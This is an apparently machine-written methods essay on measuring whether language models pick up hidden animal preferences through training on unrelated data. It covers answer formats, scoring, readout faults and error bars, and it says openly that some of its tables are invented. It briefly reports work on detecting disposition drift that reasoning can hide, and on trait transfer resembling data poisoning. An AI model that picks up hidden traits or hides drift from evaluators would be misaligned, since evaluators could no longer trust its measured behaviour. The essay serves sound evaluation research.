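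Open questions let the model name any animal, which avoids a ceiling for most targets but creates a floor. In Yanagisawa and colleagues' measurements, the untrained Qwen model gave the cat a probability of only 1.7 per cent. Detecting a shift of 1 nat from that baseline takes about 600 replies per model, compared with 66 for a question with two evenly matched options. The 1,000 replies in Feng and colleagues' test would be enough to detect this shift, but not a shift of 0.5 nats.

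The replies can also fail to answer the question. Many of Feng and colleagues' student models gave "Qwen", the model's own name, as their favourite animal, yet in answers to everyday questions they mentioned the animal they had been trained towards. A one-word test would have missed their preference for that animal. On a lettered list they would have had to choose an animal, although nobody knows whether they would have chosen that one.

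Feng and colleagues therefore recommend also asking the model for something unrelated, such as a short story, and counting how often the target appears. This shows whether the preference affects the model's ordinary behaviour, which no list of animals can show. The results are harder to interpret, because a cat may appear in a story only because the model has learned that stories often contain cats. The test therefore needs a control, and enough stories to estimate how often cats would appear without the preference.

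When the probabilities are available, a third method needs neither the list nor sampling. Feng and colleagues followed an animal question with an unfinished reply, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measured the probability that the target was the next word, averaged over eight templates. This measure responded earlier than the sampled replies and sometimes showed a shift even when those replies never named the animal. Supplying the start of the answer also makes "Qwen" a less natural continuation.

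### Matching the format to the study

With an open model, a list of about five animals in a Latin square is a sensible main test. Adding a pair test of the cat and one well-matched rival, in both orders, raises the number of forward passes per wording from five to seven. If the control and the trained model answer both versions, the researcher can see whether the preference shift depends on the distractors. Only the five-option version shows how each rival's share changed.

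When only answer letters are available, the researcher should use the pilot results to choose the number of options. If the cat gets about half the choices against a good rival, a two-option question is the most efficient test, and two or three distractors are worth adding mainly to detect false signals. If the cat's share is far from half, the researcher should adjust the strength of its rivals before choosing the number of options.

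Researchers should include open questions in either case, because 1,000 one-word replies take little compute and can reveal favourites missing from the list. A very long list is justified when the model will have to choose from one in use, for example from a hundred products. Researchers should then test a list of that length, since results from five options may not predict what the model picks from a hundred.

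## Scoring the answers and checking that the distractors helped

Whether distractors are informative depends on the choice of score. If a study reports only how often the trained model picks the cat, readers cannot see how the shares for the penguin and the phoenix changed. The invented data below are average shares over 50 wordings of the question, with the order of the options balanced.

| Animal | Role | Control | Trained | Change in points | Proportion of its share kept | Shift in cat's log-odds against it |
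|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | target | 30% | 42% | +12 | – | – |
| Lion | rival | 30% | 25% | −5 | 83% | +0.52 |
| Panda | rival | 20% | 16% | −4 | 80% | +0.56 |
| Penguin | distractor | 12% | 10% | −2 | 83% | +0.52 |
| Phoenix | distractor | 8% | 7% | −1 | 88% | +0.47 |

The cat's log-odds against all its rivals rose from ln(30/70) = −0.85 to ln(42/58) = −0.32, a shift of 0.52 nats. If training had changed only the cat's value, every rival would have kept 58/70, or 83 per cent, of its share. The rivals kept between 80 and 88 per cent, which is consistent with a change only to the cat's value. If the figures came from 1,000 independent replies per model, a chi-squared test of whether the rivals kept the same proportions relative to one another would give 0.23, below the 7.81 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level.

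Flattening can't explain the result, because it would have raised the two distractors. Drift that happens to favour the cat could still explain it, and only a suitable control can rule that out.

### What each score hides

| Score | Result in the invented data | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Target share | +12 points | Which rivals lost, and whether a ceiling limited the gain |
| Log-odds against all rivals | +0.52 nats | Which rivals lost, and how much the model's choices changed |
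| Log-odds against the lion | +0.52 nats | Whether the cat rose or the lion fell |
| Win rate | Needs the result for each wording | The size of the shift |
| All five shifts | The whole table | Variation between wordings and between training runs |

Log-odds against a single rival are the easiest to misread. Suppose the trained model had instead given cat 33 per cent, lion 20, panda 24, penguin 14 and phoenix 9. The cat's log-odds against the lion would have risen by 0.50 nats, almost as much as before. But its share would have risen by only three percentage points and its log-odds against all rivals by only 0.14 nats, because the main change was the lion's fall in popularity.

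A win rate has its own ceiling, as in the five-animal test, so it should accompany a measure of size.

Some studies subtract the average shift of the other options from the shift of the one they care about. *From Retrieval to Weights* does this to measure how much a small model learned from a person's browsing history. The subtraction adds no information when the options' shares add up to one. If the cat gains 12 points, its four rivals lose an average of three, so the difference is 15, which is always 1.25 times the cat's own gain. A second measure in the same study, which compares one wrong answer with only the other wrong answers, is more useful for preference tests. Comparing the lion with the other three rivals would show whether a liking for cats had spread to another member of the cat family.

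Researchers who use log-odds also need to say whether they averaged before or after converting to them. Suppose training adds 1 nat on two wordings, one where the cat starts at 50 per cent and one where it starts at 99. Averaging the two log-odds shifts gives 1 nat, but averaging the shares first and then converting gives a shift of 0.77 nats.

### Faults in reading the answer

All these scores assume that the letter probabilities reflect the model's answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can fail. The model may be about to begin with something other than an option letter, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may begin with a word that matches an option letter, as in "A possible answer could be C". In the published five-animal question, a model that started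 to write "A cat" would raise the score of option A, the phoenix.

Rescaling the letters' probabilities to add up to one doesn't fix this, because their relative values may mean little when the model is not about to write a letter. Cappelletti and colleagues compared only the letters and measured an accuracy of 33.9 per cent for Gemma 2 9B on MMLU, a broad knowledge test where chance is about 25. When they started the model's reply with a phrase like "my answer is:", accuracy rose to 72.1 per cent. A plain instruction in the prompt instead raised it to 70.2. Ministral 8B gained less than two points from the phrase, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the model. On a test of moral decisions, the phrase lowered Gemma 7B's accuracy from 77.5 to 64.3 per cent. A preference test has no right answers against which to detect such a change, so the control and the trained model should both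 get the same phrase, and a pilot should compare results with and without it.

Models may also refuse instead of giving one of the answer letters. *SDialog* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests, since most refusals begin that way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse less on multiple-choice questions than when they answer freely, and attributes the drop to the format.

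The letter I causes a further problem as a label because it is also a word, and any lettered list of nine or more options includes it. Magistrali and colleagues used M and I as labels for their pairwise judge, so any probability the judge assigned to a sentence beginning "I prefer" or "I cannot" would have counted as a vote for response I. Because the judge received every pair in both orders, these votes would have been split evenly between the two sequences, weakening the judge's signal without favouring either sequence.

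Many commercial services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so the probabilities of some options may be missing, as *Survey Response Generation* (2025) points out. For GPT-4o the limit was 20 tokens, and the option letters were consistently among them in the tests for *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of fables and their morals. An unpopular distractor is the option most likely to be missing. Recording it as zero would make the log-odds against it infinite, so it is safer to treat the probability of the least likely token returned as an upper limit on the distractor's probability.

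Training can make one model's letter choices unreliable without affecting the other's. In *From Retrieval to Weights*, models trained on running text did no better than chance when they answered control questions by letter. These questions had known answers, and each answer appeared equally often in every position. Scoring the text of each option instead gave 70 to 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for the untrained model and 25 per cent for guessing. A preference study could include a few such questions in the same format. If the trained model can no longer answer "Which of these animals barks?" with the right letter, its letter choices are poor evidence of its preferences.

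Scoring the text can also mislead. On the study's main questions, the training seemed to improve agreement with each person's answers by five percentage points, but the gain disappeared once the researchers corrected for how likely each option's text was without the question.

Letting the model reason before it answers can completely hide a change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked like those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the share rose. Reading answer letters from a single forward pass corresponds to having reasoning off, so a null result from answers written after reasoning would not contradict a change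 found this way.

The simplest safeguard is to publish the total probability on the listed letters for both models. If it falls from 98 per cent in the control to 40 per cent in the trained model, a rescaled 42 per cent for the cat is only 17 per cent of the trained model's replies. A sample of complete written answers would show what the other 60 per cent contain.

### Paired differences per question

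Both models answer the same questions, so the natural unit of analysis is the difference on each one. If dᵢ is the trained model's score on question i minus the control's, the standard error of the average difference over n questions is

SE = √(Var(d)/n).

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this because two models tend to find the same questions easy or hard, and pairing removes that shared variation. When their scores vary equally and have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. (Miller's worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, puts the saving at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

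*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) applied paired differences to animal preferences. Teacher models with a favourite animal paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals, and GPT-4.1 nano students were trained on the paraphrases. Each model then answered 50 open questions 200 times. The "neutral" students below were trained on paraphrases from a teacher without a favourite.

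| Animal | Untrained | Neutral | Trained towards it | Difference from neutral | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% | +19.1 | 12.3 to 25.9 |
| Eagle | 13.6% | 18.9% | 30.1% | +11.1 | 5.4 to 16.9 |
| Owl | 12.9% | 13.4% | 16.9% | +3.6 | −1.1 to 8.2 |
| Elephant | 6.0% | 8.8% | 11.4% | +2.6 | 1.0 to 4.3 |
| Wolf | 2.9% | 3.4% | 5.5% | +2.1 | 0.3 to 4.0 |

The dolphin's interval corresponds to a standard error of 3.5 points. The usual formula for a proportion, which treats the 10,000 replies per model as independent, would have given 0.7 and made the result look five times as precise as it was. Almost all the uncertainty comes from differences between wordings, so even with 20 replies per question instead of 200, the standard error would have been at most 4.0. A researcher with a fixed budget should write more wordings before collecting more replies to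 each.

Pairing also explains why the elephant's small shift is statistically significant and the owl's larger one is not. The elephant's gain varied much less from question to question.

### Rewordings as clusters

Clustered standard errors account for the similarity between related questions by adding the products of deviations within each group. Miller found they were 3.05 times as large as ordinary standard errors for DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times as large for MGSM, which repeats each math problem in several languages.

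Kaplan built this into the test. Each of 30 basic questions on a topic such as accepting oversight appears in six paraphrases, and the analysis resamples whole questions, keeping each one's paraphrases together. By that standard, the 50 wordings in the five-animal test are a single question. With one cluster, the clustered formula for paired differences gives a standard error of exactly zero, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. One cluster can't show how much clusters vary, so this zero doesn't measure the uncertainty in the result.

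Showing that a model likes cats in general would therefore take several different questions, such as which animal it would choose for a logo, a story or a pet, each with its own paraphrases.

Repeated replies to one wording also form a cluster, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples them together. The library also corrects for the number of comparisons. This matters for a study with three targets and three training methods, because nine independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 37 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

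### Training runs as the unit of replication

Extra questions and extra training runs reduce different parts of the uncertainty. If σ_q is the standard deviation of the difference between questions and σ_r its standard deviation between pairs of training runs, then with Q questions and R pairs of runs

SE² ≈ σ_q²/Q + σ_r²/R.

Suppose σ_q is 10 points and σ_r is 5. With 50 questions and one pair of runs, the standard error is 5.2 points. Using 200 questions lowers it only to 5.0, but using five pairs of runs with the original 50 questions lowers it to 2.6. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes mixed-effects models, which estimate such sources of variation together and extend the paired analysis to more than two models.

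Variation between runs can be larger than the effects under study. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training a model to reason in Greek, it exceeded the effect of every change to the data or the training recipe. Detecting an effect of 6.3 percentage points would have taken about 11 runs per condition, and detecting one of 3.2 points about 40. By the same arithmetic, detecting a 12-point shift would take about three runs per condition, or somewhat more because three runs are too few to estimate the variation well. The share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent across three runs of one recipe, so a readout fault can also be common in one run and nearly absent in another.

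Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, can't replace separate runs. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging each model over five consecutive checkpoints raised a comparison from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. Averaging removes noise in the answers, but it doesn't remove the peculiarities of a run, because all of that run's checkpoints share them. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore treats checkpoints as repeated measurements of one run.

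The choice of which runs to report also affects the results. For each training set-up, Feng and colleagues report results from the learning rate (the size of the training steps) at which the student expressed the preference most strongly. This suits their question of how much a set-up can transfer. It would inflate the result in a test of whether any transfer occurred, because the best of five runs with no real effect is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. When they instead chose the learning rate by how well the student predicted unseen number sequences, the owl and dog students showed little transfer.

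In Gisler and colleagues' controls, the untrained model named the eagle in 13.6 per cent of replies in one experiment and 14.0 per cent in another, so the measurement was steady. The neutral students named it in 18.9 per cent of replies after training on unrelated sentences and 13.5 per cent after training on hostile sentences about eagles. That gap of 5.4 points is half the size of the reported eagle effect. It may come from the sentences or from chance differences between runs. The published intervals cover only variation between questions, so they can't be used to tell which.

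### The trait-by-trait table

A study with several targets can use its trained models as controls for one another. The table below uses invented numbers to show the change in the natural logarithm of each animal's share compared with the control. Its first row comes from the worked data. Each row is a student and each column is an animal, so the diagonal cells show each student's shift towards its own target.

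| Student trained towards | Cat | Lion | Panda | Penguin | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | **+0.34** | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.13 |
| Lion | −0.14 | **+0.31** | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.29 |
| Panda | +0.06 | −0.03 | **+0.05** | −0.09 | −0.13 |

A linear model splits each cell into parts:

yᵢⱼ = μ + rᵢ + cⱼ + γ·[i = j] + noise.

Here μ is the overall average, rᵢ is how far student i moved on every animal, and cⱼ is how far animal j moved in every student. The bracket equals 1 when animal j is student i's target and 0 otherwise, so γ is the extra shift of each student towards its own target. The cⱼ term removes drift, such as a general rise in the penguin's share after any training on numbers. The logarithm is useful because, under Luce's rule, a gain for one animal lowers the log-share of all the others by the same amount, which rᵢ absorbs. With plain shares, γ would include the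 rivals' losses as part of the target's gain.

For the three target columns, γ is the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of the other cells, 0.23 − (−0.11) = 0.35 nats after rounding. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.08 to 0.61, because nine cells leave only three degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

Adding the distractors' columns raises the degrees of freedom from three to seven and narrows the interval for γ to between 0.20 and 0.50. The distractors have no diagonal cell, and the estimate of γ stays at 0.35. Adding the columns requires no extra training, but the narrower interval depends on the assumptions that the distractors are about as noisy as the targets and that training towards one animal has no real effect on particular others.

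The assumption that most effects are close to zero can be badly wrong. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compared 16 combinations of training choices, at first with one run each, and relied on this assumption to estimate the noise from the effects themselves at 0.0102 nats. Repeated runs later implied about 0.0018 nats for the same kind of comparison. The first estimate was nearly six times too large because it included real effects. If the distractors are unusually stable, the noise estimate could instead be too low.

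A positive γ means that students moved towards their own targets more than general drift would predict. Because γ is an average, it can be positive even if some targets failed. In the invented table, the student trained towards the panda moved slightly more towards the cat. Magistrali and colleagues saw a similar failure when they gave their test to students trained by Cloud's original method. The lion student's largest shift was not towards the lion. Position bias could also produce a positive γ if each target keeps one letter throughout, since training could make each student favour a different letter.

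Distractors are unnecessary for this purpose when there are enough targets. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* uses the same 55 animals as targets and as possible answers. A complete table of targets against answers would have 3,025 cells, 2,970 of them off the diagonal. The "other animals" condition in Cloud's study is a simpler version that compares each diagonal cell with the rest of its column.

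### An experiment to test the case for distractors

Magistrali and colleagues gave three testable reasons for adding the phoenix and the penguin. The experiment would give the same models three nested lists: cat and lion; cat, lion and panda; and all five animals. Balancing the order takes 2, 3 and 5 prompts per wording, respectively, so 50 wordings take 500 forward passes per model. Ten control runs and ten trained runs would need 10,000 short passes, which take little compute compared with 20 rounds of training.

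The worked data would be a poor test of whether distractors help, because none of the lists has a ceiling effect for them to reduce. If Luce's rule holds, the cat gains 12.7 points on the list of two, 13.1 on the list of three and 12.0 on the list of five. The experiment should include one target that the control picks about half the time on the shortest list and another that it picks at least 90 per cent of the time.

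Three measurements correspond to the three claims:

- Discriminative power is the gap between the average trained run and the average control run, divided by the standard deviation between runs. If the researcher samples letters, every list should get the same number of replies.
- False positives are pairs of control runs that the study's decision rule would declare different.
- The ceiling is the share of questions on which the control gives the target more than 95 per cent.

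Ten controls form 45 pairs, but at most five of them can be independent, so the estimated false positive rate will be imprecise. The spread of the target's score across the ten controls is a less noisy measure of the same problem. The controls must also differ only by chance. In the five-animal study, a judge with no favourite still had to choose sequences for the control, and it preferred those the model found most likely. The control's labels therefore contained a signal of their own, and the swapped students' labels did not simply reverse it.

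Two of Kaplan's checks would strengthen the design. The first is a null test, which compares two sets of replies sampled from the same model and should find no difference. The second is to train students on data in which none, a quarter, half or all of the labels come from the biased judge, which would show the smallest share that each list can detect.

| Claim | Evidence for distractors | Evidence against |
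|---|---|---|
| They lift the ceiling | Fewer questions exceed 95 per cent on the list of five, and strong doses become easier to tell apart | The share of such questions hardly changes, or log-odds on the short list separate the doses equally well |
| They increase discriminative power | The standardised gap is larger with five options than with three | The gap is the same or smaller |
| They reduce spurious signals | Fewer control pairs pass as preference shifts, because the shifts of the distractors expose them | As many control pairs pass as on the short lists |

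The results will probably be mixed. According to the ceiling calculations, distractors help only when the target is popular and the answer letters are sampled, so for a model whose probabilities can be read directly, the main benefit should be in the third row.

The experiment would also show whether the shift in log-odds of cat against lion differs more between lists than between runs. If it does, greater discriminative power would be hard to interpret, because the longer list would be measuring a different shift. A fourth list of cat, lion and penguin would test whether the third option needs to be an animal that some model was trained towards. If the penguin works no better than the panda, it doesn't, and the benefit comes from having another rival.

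### What a paper should report

- The full prompt, the option set, the orders used, and which rivals are distractors.
- How the researchers chose the distractors, and whether they fixed the list before seeing any trained model's answers.
- The share of every option in the control and the trained models, with the total probability on the listed letters before rescaling.
- The unit of each shift, and whether averaging came before or after any conversion to log-odds.
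- The share of refusals and other unusable replies in each model, with a check of letters against written answers.
- The number of training runs, the rule for choosing among them, and the result of each run.
- Whether the error bars cover wordings, distinct questions or training runs.
- The differences between control runs on the same test.
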